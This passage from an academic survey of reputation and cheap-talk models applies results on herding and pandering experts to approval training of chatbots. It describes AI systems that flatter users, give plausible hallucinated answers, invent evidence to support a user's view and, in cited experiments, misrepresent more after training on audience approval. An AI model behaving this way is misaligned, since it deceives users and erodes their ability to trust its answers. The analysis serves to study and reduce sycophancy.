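Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider an expert who cares about the accuracy of the principal's estimate as well as his reputation. He still shades his report unless he gives no weight to reputation. The harm to her estimate grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain in reputation is proportional to its size, so a very small misreport helps his reputation and does almost no harm. If he gives reputation enough weight, he can again send at most two informative messages, or three when the prior is centred on the neutral state. The same supplement shows that in this model an evaluator who never learns the truth gets no information, except when the prior is centred in this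 way.

Experts can also protect their reputations by saying nothing. In *Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding* (Guembel and Rossetto, 2009), the expert knows how easily a listener could misunderstand him on a given question, but the listener does not. The prior is even, so an expert with two possible signals would be honest if there were no risk of misunderstanding. If he speaks on a question that is easily misunderstood, he risks blame for errors caused by the misunderstanding, while silence leaves his reputation unchanged. In equilibrium he speaks only when the risk of misunderstanding is as low as it can be for that listener. If he must address everyone at once, he speaks only when this holds for every listener, so he may say less to a wider audience.

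### Earlier advice becomes the prior

The theory began with Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), which showed that a manager may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information of his own. This wastes information, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about his reputation in the labour market.

In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment*, two managers decide one after the other. Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make correlated errors. If able managers tend to be wrong together, a manager who disagrees with his predecessor makes both look more likely to be incompetent, whatever the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the paper that correlation is generally unnecessary. It had seemed essential because the original model fixed the prior at a single special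 value.

With the abilities used above, that value is 0.5. If the first expert honestly reports a high signal, the probability of the high state rises to 0.75, the edge of the honest range. A second expert with a low signal is then indifferent between honesty and imitation, so even a slight correlation would make him imitate. But if the prior starts at 0.6, the first expert's report raises it to 0.82. The second expert is now outside the range and says "high" whatever he has found, even though his errors are independent of the first expert's. In a long enough sequence of such experts, this is certain to happen eventually, and nobody learns anything more after that.

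Consulting several experts at the same time avoids this sequence, but it doesn't help when the prior is already too confident. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that signals are independent given the state and the experts' abilities, and that payoffs are linear in reputation, so an expert's payoff is an average weighted by the evaluator's beliefs about everyone's ability. An expert may want to outshine the others, but under these assumptions his message doesn't affect the evaluator's opinion of them, so he behaves just as he would alone.

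At a prior of 0.8, ten experts would all say "high", whatever their signals. Suppose eight of them had low signals and two had high ones. Each low signal multiplies the odds of the low state by 3, and each high signal divides them by 3. Honest reports would have turned the principal's odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the high state into about 182 to 1 against it. Instead, she hears unanimous agreement and learns nothing from it, so her odds stay at 4 to 1.

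Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier results showing that a principal can extract the whole truth from biased but perfectly informed experts by consulting several of them at once. Under the assumptions above, this does not work with reputation-minded experts, because the prior draws them all in the same direction. The result for reputation-minded experts does not cover a contest in which the expert with the best reputation takes the whole reward.

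### Experts who know how good they are

In the model so far, the expert does not know his own ability. An expert with a track record probably does, and knowing it gives him a reason to move his advice away from the prior.

When the prior probability of the high state is 0.8, an able expert who gets a low signal revises it to 0.31, while a less able one revises it only to 0.73. If each expert named the state he thought more likely, only able experts would say "low", so saying it would prove ability even if the state turned out to be high. Less able experts would therefore want to say "low" too.

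In the equilibrium Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, experts with high signals say "high", able experts with low signals say "low", and less able experts with low signals choose at random. With the abilities used here, these less able experts say "low" about 55 per cent of the time, although they think the high state more likely. A wrong "low" leaves an expert with a reputation of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a wrong "high", because a bold mistake is still some evidence of confidence.

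The principal benefits when experts know their own ability. At a prior of 0.8, hearing "low" lowers her estimate to about 0.51, whereas she learned nothing at that prior from experts who did not know their ability. In this model an informative equilibrium exists at every prior, because the most able experts are always confident enough to contradict the prior.

The direction of the misreport depends on what the evaluator thinks the expert is reporting. If she thinks the report is his raw signal, he still shades it toward the prior, though in some of the examples an abler expert has less reason to do so. If she thinks it is his considered estimate, he exaggerates its distance from the prior to seem able. Able experts trust their findings more, so their estimates tend to be further from the prior.

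Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, similarly conclude that managers herd when they know nothing about their own ability and "anti-herd" when they know enough about it. Managers who anti-herd contradict the prior or other people's choices more than the evidence warrants, which also wastes information.

Other models connect exaggeration to the stages of a career or to the power to decide. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to appear a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative, sticking to his own earlier view and refusing to change his investments in response to new information.

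In Levy (2004), *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, decision makers who care about their careers contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some avoid consulting advisers even though the advice is free. Even advisers who care only about the outcome bias their advice to such a decision maker, because they expect him to use it badly.

Concern for reputation therefore does not always produce yes-men. An expert shifts his advice most toward the prior when he is unsure of his own ability and the prior is strong. An expert who knows he is good, or wants people to think so, may shift his advice away from the prior.

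### Paying for probabilities

A principal who will see the outcome can not only form an opinion of the expert but also commit in advance to paying him by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the expert earns the most on average when he reports the probability he actually believes.

One such rule pays 1 − (p − x)², where p is the probability he states for the high state, and x is 1 if that state occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If he really believes the probability is b, his average payment is

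1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)².

His choice of p affects only the last term, which penalizes him least when p equals b. The table below compares this rule with reputation at a prior of 0.8. The reputations are those he would have if the evaluator believed his reports.

| | After a low signal | After a high signal |
|---|---|---|
| His probability of the high state | 0.571 | 0.923 |
| Expected reputation if he says "low" | 0.371 | 0.231 |
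| Expected reputation if he says "high" | 0.429 | 0.569 |
| Average payment if he forecasts 0.571 | 0.755 | 0.805 |
| Average payment if he forecasts 0.923 | 0.631 | 0.929 |

Under the scoring rule, the expert states 0.571 after a low signal and 0.923 after a high one, so the principal can tell which signal he had. A low signal lowers his expected reward under both schemes. With reputation, he can reduce the loss by saying "high", but under the scoring rule a false forecast only lowers his average payment further.

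Just asking for probabilities would not achieve this. An expert who cared only about his reputation would say 0.923 even if his signal were low, for the same reason that he said "high" before.

The rule also gives him some reason to do the study, because he earns more on average with a better-informed forecast. In this example, though, the gain is small: without the study he would state 0.8 and earn 0.84, and with it he earns 0.868. As with integrity contracts, the principal may need to offer large payments to make careful work worthwhile.

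The payments must also be large enough to outweigh his concern for reputation, which remains when the firm introduces a scoring rule. Suppose he can forecast either 0.571 or 0.923, and the evaluator sees his choice. After a low signal, forecasting 0.923 instead of the honest 0.571 lowers his score by 0.124 and raises his reputation by 0.057. To keep him honest, the firm must therefore pay him, for each point of score, at least 46 per cent of what he would gain if the evaluator went from certain that he was the less able type to certain that he was the able one. For an analyst whose career depends on his reputation, that could be a great deal of money.

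Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a different payment, which depends only on the expert's message. In the two-signal example, it is a bonus for saying "low". If reputation is worth one unit over its full range, any bonus between 0.057 and 0.338 makes experts honest whether they have found good or bad news. With a smaller bonus, experts who have found bad news still hide it, and with a larger one, experts who have found good news claim to have found bad news. To choose the bonus, the firm must know the prior and how reliable its experts are. The scoring rule doesn't require this knowledge, but the firm must be able to observe the outcome and tie a payment to it.

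Those two requirements exclude much of the work that Prendergast's model describes, where the truth comes out too late to base pay on it. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to score. If a pessimistic forecast leads the firm to cancel a project, nobody will find out whether the project would have succeeded.

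## Choosing between two advisers: when comparison rewards the truth

A principal who won't see the outcome in time cannot use a scoring rule, but she can hear two advisers and decide which to trust. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) analyse such a contest in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. The main case they have in mind is human raters comparing two chatbots' answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen had found that an expert who cares about his reputation generally won't be fully honest. In Hörner and Onuchic's contest, however, an adviser who knows the truth can do best by reporting it, even if nobody ever checks the outcome.

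### An expert, a quack and a rough idea of the answer

Suppose a manager asks how much a price cut will change her firm's yearly profit. The answer is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1 (in millions). One of her two advisers, the expert, knows the exact figure. The other, whom Hörner and Onuchic call the quack, knows nothing about it. The advisers know which of them is the expert, but the manager considers each equally likely to be.

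She also has a private signal, a rough estimate that differs from the truth by at most e, with every error in that range equally likely. If e is 0.5 and her estimate is 0.2, she can rule out any figure below −0.3 or above 0.7, but she has no reason to prefer one figure between those limits to another. Hörner and Onuchic liken such a signal to knowing a few elementary facts. Someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a bogus historian who gets this wrong, but not one who never brings it up.

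Both advisers name a figure at the same time, and the manager must choose one adviser. She wants to choose the expert, and each adviser wants to be chosen.

Suppose for now that the expert is honest and the quack picks a figure at random from the whole range. If only one figure is plausible given her signal, it must be the expert's. If both are plausible, each adviser is equally likely to be the expert, and she can choose either without lowering her chance of being right. Both figures are plausible with probability e − e²/3, and she is wrong in half of those cases, so her probability of error is

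(1/2)(e − e²/3).

With e = 0.5 this is about 0.21, compared with 0.5 if she tossed a coin. In the 58 per cent of cases where only one figure is plausible, she learns the exact answer. Across all cases, the advice removes 77 per cent of the variance that her own signal leaves.

A better-informed manager, with a smaller e, learns the exact answer more often: 77 per cent of the time when e is 0.25, compared with 33 per cent when e is 1. The less-informed manager's variance still falls by more on average, because she was more uncertain to begin with. Hörner and Onuchic apply this to news audiences, where the same mix of reliable and unreliable sources may widen the gap in who knows the exact truth while narrowing the gap in how uncertain people are.

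### Breaking ties toward the less expected figure

If the manager breaks ties evenly, the quack has no reason to guess at random. He wins half of the times his figure is plausible and never otherwise, so he does best by giving the figure most likely to fall within her range. This pulls his advice toward the prior. With e = 0.5, the best figure is 0, which is plausible half the time, while 1 is plausible only a quarter of the time. He would win 25 per cent of the time by saying 0, compared with 21 per cent by guessing at random.

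She would expect this and become suspicious of figures near 0, so she would no longer find the two advisers equally credible when both figures are plausible. Breaking ties evenly therefore cannot make the quack willing to choose any figure in the range. Hörner and Onuchic solve this by having her favour whichever of two plausible figures is farther from the middle of the range. Fewer figures pass her test towards the ends. The table shows how many ties the quack must win with each figure for all of them to serve him equally well.

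| Quack's figure (positive or negative) | Chance that it is plausible | Chance that he wins if she breaks ties evenly | Share of ties he must win | Chance that he then wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 18% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

Several rules for breaking ties produce these shares. In one, the probability that she chooses the more extreme figure depends only on how extreme it is. That probability is about one half if the figure is close to 0, 63 per cent if it is 0.5, 74 per cent if it is 0.75 and 83 per cent if it is 1. The quack then gains nothing by moving toward the middle, so he may as well guess at random.

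Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert does best by reporting the truth, whatever it is, even though the rule gives a bonus for extreme figures. If he exaggerates, he risks failing the manager's test, which his true figure always passes. For example, if the truth is 0 and he says 0.5, his figure will be implausible half the time. The bonus is just large enough to compensate a quack, who is guessing whichever figure he gives, but too small to compensate an expert for giving up a figure that is certain to pass.

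Too large a bonus for extreme figures would make a quack avoid the middle instead of crowding into it. If the manager always chose the more extreme of two plausible figures, a quack who said 0 would never win, while any figure of 0.5 or more in either direction would win a quarter of the time. The right bonus also depends on how much the manager knows. At the end of the range, the rule described above has her choose the more extreme figure in 92 per cent of ties if e is 0.25, but in only 67 per cent if e is 1.

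### Being chosen and being believed

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert's payoff is the evaluator's opinion of his ability. Suppose the manager paid her advisers in the same way, with a bonus proportional to the probability that each is the expert. When both figures are plausible, that probability is one half for each, so she would have to pay them equally. The quack's average bonus would equal his chance of winning if she broke ties evenly, and he would say 0 again. But a manager who chooses one adviser can pick the bolder one more often even when she finds both equally credible.

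Hörner and Onuchic argue that this freedom removes the pull toward the prior in their model. They think a payoff based on belief suits people who value esteem for its own sake, and a payoff from being chosen suits cases where belief matters because it affects a later decision, such as whom to hire or which AI system to deploy.

The contrast only partly explains the more hopeful result. Hörner and Onuchic's expert also knows the truth perfectly, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's has a noisy signal and, in the main model, doesn't know how able he is. Hörner and Onuchic show that their expert can remain honest even with imperfect information, as long as the less-informed adviser's signal is a garbled version of his. Their proof doesn't cover advisers with independent sources, which two chatbots that search different documents might have.

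Approval training seems to reward answers for being chosen, but this differs from rewarding them for being believed only if undecided raters lean toward the less expected answer. If raters instead split evenly whenever two answers seem equally credible, the reward model will score those answers equally, and the uninformed system will again do best by giving the answer that most raters find plausible.

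This conflicts with good survey practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends an "unsure" option because a forced choice may not reflect any real preference. But in the manager's contest, the undecided cases are what keep the quack from pandering. If she declared them draws or threw them out, the quack could still avoid losing by being plausible, so he would say 0.

A stronger power to abstain would have the opposite effect. Hörner and Onuchic note that if the evaluator could choose nobody and commit to a rule in advance, she could always identify the expert, because both advisers know who he is. For example, she could ask both who the expert is and choose nobody if they disagreed, so the quack would gain nothing by lying. This would be hard to apply to chatbots, since one system rarely knows what information another had.

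### When pandering returns

The expert stays honest in every variation that Hörner and Onuchic analyse, but the quack's even spread of guesses depends on every answer being equally likely, on neither adviser starting as the favourite, and on a signal that rules answers in or out without ranking them.

If true answers bunch near the centre, the quack may stop giving extreme ones. Suppose the probability of a figure falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at −1 and 1, and e is still 0.5. The quack then never gives a figure above about 0.77 or below about −0.77. About 5 per cent of true answers lie outside that range, and when the expert gives one, the manager recognises him at once. But her overall probability of error is higher than before, at about 0.28, because the two advisers' figures are now closer together and her signal separates them less often.

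A head start in reputation has a similar effect on the adviser who has it. If the manager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first adviser is the expert, he stays within 0.67 of the centre when he is the quack. The second adviser still uses the whole range when he is the quack. The manager's probability of error falls to about 0.19 because she starts with better information about the advisers, but the first adviser's false answers are now closer to what she expects.

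The third condition is probably the least realistic, because most people's background knowledge doesn't divide answers cleanly into possible and impossible. If large errors in the manager's signal are rare but always possible, the quack uses every figure but gives moderate ones too often, even when all answers are equally likely beforehand. He can favor moderate figures only to a limited extent, because giving them more often would expose him as a quack.

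With smooth noise of this kind, exact ties almost never occur, so the manager no longer needs an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. She knows that quacks favour the middle, so she is slightly suspicious of a moderate figure and leans toward the more extreme one. She will still choose the moderate figure if her own signal is near the middle. An adviser who is slightly more credible wins the whole contest, whereas a bonus proportional to belief would pay that adviser only slightly more.

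### A theory of sycophantic hallucination

A hallucination is a false answer that an AI system presents as fact. In Hörner and Onuchic's application, the expert is a grounded system, one with access to the document, data or tool that the question requires, and the quack is a system without that access. The grounded system answers truthfully, so every hallucination comes from the ungrounded one, which gives a plausible answer because a rater might choose it.

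In the basic model, these false answers have the same overall distribution as true ones and do not lean toward what raters expect. In the variations, they shift toward safe answers, which Hörner and Onuchic identify with sycophancy. They suggest testing the theory by changing the subject of the questions or the reputation of the system raters think they are judging. A chatbot with a famous name should make more conventional mistakes than an unknown one when neither has the facts.

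In the poetry experiment by Sharma and colleagues, assistants went along with a false attribution even though they could name the real poet. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that informed systems answer truthfully. The result is consistent with the model only if the assistants' training had not led to the honest equilibrium, or if their raters wanted something other than the better-informed answer.

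In the theory's best case, the rater becomes better at telling the two answers apart, but this does not stop the ungrounded system from hallucinating. The system does not learn to admit ignorance, because the rater must choose one of two answers and both must answer the question.

### Whether approval training meets the conditions

The manager has to keep her signal private. If she tells both advisers that her own estimate is 0.2, the quack can pick a figure at random between −0.3 and 0.7. The expert's figures are spread over the same range when the manager's estimate is 0.2, so the quack's figure will always be plausible. She then has no better than an even chance of identifying the expert, although she still knows that one of the two figures is right. People often reveal their view in the same way when they ask a chatbot a question, and as in Prendergast's model, this makes them much less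 able to judge the answer.

Raters would also have to lean toward the answer that seems less obvious. Hörner and Onuchic point out that the evaluator never has to choose an answer she finds less credible, so she loses nothing by following the rule. That makes it easier to follow than an integrity contract, under which a supervisor must ignore a finding she may disbelieve. But in an exact tie she also has no motive of her own to follow the rule, so even a small preference for a comfortable answer would reverse it. There is some evidence that raters have such a preference. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had marked as equally correct, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical text more helpful. Typical wording can still express an unexpected claim, so this doesn't directly measure the model's tie-breaking rule,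 but it suggests that raters may lean toward the more obvious answer.

Some raters may not make the comparison at all. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully or may judge them by length, tone or formatting. Developers could instruct paid raters to prefer the less expected of two equally credible answers, but they would have to specify how strong that preference should be, and the right strength varies with each rater's knowledge.

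There are also equilibria besides the honest one. One is uninformative, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, and leaves the manager wrong half the time. In another, the expert only says whether the figure is positive or negative, and the quack guesses. With e = 0.5, the manager is then wrong 31 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent when the expert is fully honest.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the manager cannot improve on the honest equilibrium by committing to a different rule in advance or by arranging a debate. Once the expert is honest, any gain for the quack is an equal loss for the manager, so announcing her strategy beforehand doesn't help her. Letting the advisers speak in turn makes her worse off if e is below 0.25. However, the proof gives no reason to expect training to reach the honest equilibrium rather than another equilibrium.

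*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies whether a learning algorithm can find an informative way of communicating. The only adviser is an algorithm that estimates the payoff of each message in each situation and usually sends the best one, but occasionally tries others. The listener always knows how the algorithm currently behaves and responds as well as she can. If the same decision is best for both, learning moves away from uninformative messages, and in the baseline case every stable outcome achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. If the adviser's best decision is higher than the listener's, no outcome is stable. In simulations of this case, the adviser's messages kept changing but still left both parties better off than the best equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model.

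The first result gives some hope for the expert, since he and the manager both want her to choose him. The quack's interests are opposed to hers, so his behaviour may never settle. The algorithm's listener also adapted as it learned, whereas in the standard form of approval training the reward model stays fixed while the system learns. If raters had applied exactly the right rule, all of the quack's answers would score equally well and training would leave them as they were in the starting model. That would be harmless if the starting model's guesses already had the same distribution as true answers. If the raters' rule were slightly wrong, training would shift the guesses toward whichever answers scored best, and no evaluator would become suspicious and counteract the shift.

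*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows what can happen when evaluators are not looking for the better-informed adviser. El and Zou had two small open models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another AI model, simulating an audience, chose between the messages in each pair, and El and Zou trained the first two models on the winners. Bad behaviour became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of behaviour. The rates were often low. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent under the simpler of two training methods. Disinformation in the same model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent under the other method, but in the second model's posts it fell under both.

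The same model wrote both messages in each pair and had the product description, biography or news story to work from, so neither message came from an uninformed adviser. The audience chose the message it preferred, whereas Hörner and Onuchic's evaluator wants to find the better-informed adviser and knows enough to reject some false answers. Without that aim and that knowledge, a contest between two advisers gives neither a reason to be honest.

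## Does approval training trade one bias for another? The theoretical answer

Approval training may be worth using even where it doesn't make an adviser fully honest, if the bias it removes harms the principal more than the bias it adds. The following calculation illustrates this comparison with invented numbers.

### Both biases in one calculation

An expert knows the truth exactly. The principal's prior is right on average, and V is the variance of the truth around her prior mean. Without training, the expert reports the truth plus its own bias, b. Approval training with weight w moves the report to

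(1 − w)(truth + b) + w(prior mean).

At w = 0 the expert has only its own bias, and at w = 1 it repeats her prior. If she takes the report at face value, her average squared loss is

(1 − w)²b² + w²V.

With b = 1 and V = 4, the principal loses 1 without training. The best weight, 0.2, lowers her loss to 0.8. At a weight of 0.4 the loss is back to 1, and at full weight it is 4. Some approval training always helps this trusting principal, because a small weight reduces the expert's own bias while the loss it adds, which grows with the square of w, is still tiny. The best weight is b²/(b² + V), and at twice that weight the loss is the same as without training.

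Full training beats no training only if b² is larger than V. In that case, the principal would also do better to ignore the untrained expert and act on her prior, which is all a fully trained expert gives her. Full approval training therefore never leaves her better off than having no expert.

The untrained expert is always off by 1. At a weight of 0.4, the trained expert has the same average loss, but the size of the error depends on the truth. The report is off by only 0.6 when the truth is what the principal expected. When the truth is 4 below her expectation, the report is off by 2.2, because the pull toward her expectation and the expert's own bias both push it up. The trained expert can therefore be furthest off when the truth would surprise her, which is when she most needs an expert.

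The best weight also differs between questions. On routine questions, where V might be 0.25, a weight of 0.8 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.2. But if training produces the same deference on every question, that weight raises the loss to 2.6 on questions where V is 4. A developer who tested the system mainly on routine questions would see a large improvement and miss the higher loss on the others.

### A principal who corrects for both

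Now suppose the principal knows b and w. She expected 10, the truth is 13, and with b = 1 and w = 0.4 the expert reports 12.4. She subtracts her own share of the report (0.4 × 10 = 4), divides the remaining 8.4 by 0.6 to get 14, and subtracts the bias of 1 to get 13. The method works for any w below 1.

But she gains nothing from the training, because she could already subtract the bias from an untrained report. If the report contains noise, such as rounding or the randomness in a language model's choice of words, she is worse off, because dividing by 1 − w multiplies the variance of that noise by 1/(1 − w)². The table assumes noise with a variance of 1 and a principal who combines the corrected figure with her prior.

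| Weight on approval | Loss at face value, exact report | Loss after correction, exact report | Noise variance after correction | Loss after correction, noisy report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 2.78 | 1.64 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 25 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | no information | 4 |

Only noise that enters after the pull is magnified. Errors in the expert's own evidence shrink along with the evidence, and the division restores them to their original size. A mistaken impression of the principal's prior is magnified, as with Prendergast's yes-man, whose reversed weights multiplied his error by four.

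For a principal who knows the expert's bias, approval training makes matters worse at any weight, because it replaces a bias she can subtract with one that destroys information. For a principal who believes what she hears, it helps up to a point. Many principals are somewhere in between, and may know that an expert has an agenda without knowing its direction. If the bias is equally likely to be +1 or −1, such a principal cannot subtract it, but she can reduce her loss to 0.8 by moving the report one-fifth of the way toward her prior. Training at the best weight did exactly this for the trusting principal. A careful principal can do it herself, and can adjust the amount to how much she trusts her prior on each question.

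Correcting too much can be worse than not correcting. If the weight is 0.2 but she believes it is 0.6, her correction doubles every surprise and raises her loss from 0.8 to 5. She therefore needs to know roughly how much the expert flatters her, not just that it happens.

### Counting the prior twice

Advice that echoes the principal's prior also makes her overconfident if she mistakes it for independent evidence, and the losses above leave this out. The manager in the opening example was 80 per cent sure of success, and rose to 90 per cent when she took a flattering report for a real study. Two more such reports would take her to 98 per cent, with no new information. If a genuine unfavourable study then arrived, she would still be 96 per cent sure, when she should have been at 63. Part of the harm from double counting therefore comes later, when she discounts good evidence or stops looking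 for it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models conversations in which each user states a hypothesis, drawn at random according to her current beliefs, and the system replies with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true. It shows that the average probability users assign to each hypothesis does not change, but each user becomes more and more certain. If the initial evidence gives the right hypothesis a probability of 30 per cent, long conversations would leave about 30 per cent of users certain of the truth and 70 per cent certain of something false. Examples drawn from the real process would eventually lead all users to the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses they considered.

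An adviser can cause double counting without flattery. Its honest estimate may already take the user's opinion into account, as Atwell and colleagues think a rational adviser's should, and the user may then add her opinion again. The evaluator in the development-time example did this when she mistook the expert's sincere estimate for his raw finding. An adviser can prevent this by reporting its findings separately from its conclusions, though one trained on approval might also slant the findings toward the user's opinion.

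Users who know about the problem can protect themselves to some extent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who start undecided between a true claim and a false one, then talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial reply passes on one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to invent it. When every reply was sycophantic, users who believed the chatbot was impartial became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim in half of the conversations. The general result above implies the same figure for users who start undecided.

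Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to bar the chatbot from inventing information, so that it could flatter only by choosing which true item to mention. Fewer users became certain of the false claim, but the number still rose with the share of sycophantic replies. The second was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let them infer how often from its replies. This misled informed users much less. When most replies were sycophantic, they noticed, discounted what they heard and kept their belief close to 50 per cent, so they mainly lost information, as in the economists' models. When between a tenth and a half of the replies were sycophantic, they still became certain of the false claim more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot restricted to true items misled informed users more than one that could also invent items, probably because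 selection is harder to detect.

Bayes' rule limits the remaining risk. An undecided user starts with odds of 1 to 1 for the false claim against the true one. If her model of the chatbot is correct and the claim is false, those odds will still average 1 across conversations, however long she talks. They can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible at the start. For a popular chatbot, that could still be a great many people, and real users are unlikely to know its strategy as exactly as the simulated ones did.

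### True statements that look suspect

So far the principal has been right to worry about the expert's own bias. The same worry can also distort the advice of an expert who has no such bias. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but might be mistaken for a biased one.

In one of his examples, an investor doesn't know whether her financial adviser is honest or wants her to buy as much of an asset as possible so that he can offload it. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser has a noisy signal about it. The investor decides how much to buy, sees how the asset does, and then consults the same adviser about another decision.

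Suppose the adviser's signal is right three times in four and the principal thinks he is equally likely to be honest or biased. If honest advisers report their signals and biased ones always say "buy", her probability that he is honest rises to 100 per cent when he says "don't buy". It falls to 20 per cent if he says "buy" and is wrong. If he says "buy" and is right, it still falls, to 43 per cent, because a biased adviser was more likely than an honest one to say it. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where the advice carries information, the message biased advisers favour lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be true.

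An honest adviser who has good news about the asset therefore has a reason to hide it, even if he is neither vain nor ambitious. He wants the investor to get the next decision right, and she will give his advice less weight if she thinks he is biased. With the numbers above, and a biased adviser who cares equally about both decisions, the honest adviser still tells the truth unless he considers the second decision about twelve times as important as the first. If the second decision is important enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. Trying to stand out from biased advisers is then self-defeating, because the more often honest advisers say "don't buy" regardless of what they have found, the less the investor can learn from hearing it.

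This distortion moves advice away from the suspect message, but not always toward the prior. In Morris's model both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so neither is the expected answer. If the investor already expected the asset to do well, the distortion would push the advice away from her prior. A similar problem might arise when the best product for a chatbot's user is one that its developer sells. If raters mark down such recommendations as self-serving, training could teach the chatbot to avoid them even when they are correct.

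Concern for reputation also makes biased advisers say "buy" less often and helps the investor learn whom she is dealing with. These benefits may outweigh the loss of the information that honest advisers suppress, so Morris does not conclude that decision makers should ignore signs of bias. If advisers merely choose different words and listeners understand them, no information is lost. Even when some is lost, the investor's decisions are unbiased on average because she allows for the distortion, as the correcting principal does in the calculation above.

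The result depends on the investor suspecting bias in only one direction. If she worries equally about advisers who always want her to buy and advisers who always want her to sell, an honest adviser with only two possible signals can report them truthfully. With more possible signals, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle. An AI system whose raters feared bias on both sides might similarly learn to give noncommittal answers, although his model does not cover that case. The problem also disappears if the adviser can later prove what his signal was.

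Suspicion can do even more damage when clients are free to stay away. In the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki 2003), a mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, but customers see only which repairs he has done before. Some mechanics replace every engine. Suppose one in ten does, half of all cars really need an engine, and a customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. After four engine replacements in a row, customers would stay away even from a mechanic who had been honest each time. An honest mechanic who has just replaced three would therefore be tempted to give the next car a tune-up whatever it needs. Customers foresee this, so they would stay away after three replacements, and the same reasoning then applies after two, and so on. When the mechanic is patient, almost nobody brings him a car. *When Is Reputation Bad?* (Ely,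 Fudenberg and Levine 2008) shows that the problem persists when customers also get imperfect information about whether past repairs worked. It disappears if customers initially think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honest work.

### Reward without a career

Career models may not apply to approval training. Analysts and mechanics depend on their future reputations, but a language model has no job to keep, and a rater who compares two answers may know nothing about what the system said before.

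These results do not depend on the adviser having a career. Morris proves his main results for any payoff that rises with the decision maker's belief that the adviser is unbiased, whatever the reason. Ottaviani and Sørensen likewise allow the expert's reward to be intangible. In approval training, the reward model's score can take the place of reputation. Hörner and Onuchic make the same substitution when they treat the rater's choice as the chatbot's payoff. If raters prefer answers that seem to come from a well-informed or impartial source, training makes the system more likely to produce whatever gives that impression, even if the system has no wish to impress anyone.

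Some pandering doesn't involve reputation. The agent studied by Che and colleagues panders to get a project accepted. He must also care which project the principal chooses, so his case would fit a system trained partly on approval and partly on results better than one trained on approval alone.

The developer does have something like a career. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it increases engagement, and that training on users' positive feedback can strengthen it. A user who gives such feedback is both principal and evaluator, like Prendergast's supervisor.

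The comparison is weakest on the evaluator's side, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator later sees the truth, while raters rarely learn the truth about the answers they judge. In the development-time example, the expert didn't move all the way to the expected 15 months because the forecast would be checked against the outcome. If a rater had only her own estimate of 15 months and scored answers by how close they came to it, an answer of 15 would score highest.

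Raters are not ideal Bayesians. A rater who fails to notice a slant keeps rewarding it, unlike the wary evaluator in the career models. The equilibria of these models assume that the evaluator already expects the expert to misreport, so they are a worse guide to approval training than the models' results on what an expert gains by misreporting to someone who believes him. For the same reason, the loss from taking advice at face value is probably the more relevant one for users who don't suspect a slant.

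Averaging over many raters could make this trade much better than the calculation suggests. Suppose training pulls the report toward the average opinion of 30 raters instead of toward the principal's prior, and each rater's opinion has an error variance of 3. If their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.1, and full training would cut the principal's loss from 1 to 0.1. But if two-thirds of each rater's error variance comes from a shared misconception, the average still has an error variance of about 2, and full training would roughly double her loss.

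Averaging across raters also cannot help where they reward agreement itself. One rater may prefer an answer that agrees with an optimistic user, and another an answer that agrees with a pessimistic one. Their opinions about the facts may cancel out, but both choices favour agreeing with whatever view the prompt contains. Adding raters would only help the reward model learn that pattern more precisely.

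## Human forecasters, analysts and laboratory advisers

Most field evidence on whether experts slant their advice comes from economic forecasters and stock analysts, because they publish numbers that anyone can later compare with the outcome. This evidence is therefore mainly relevant to Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which experts want to look well informed. It is much less relevant to Prendergast's model, in which the truth comes out too late to affect pay.

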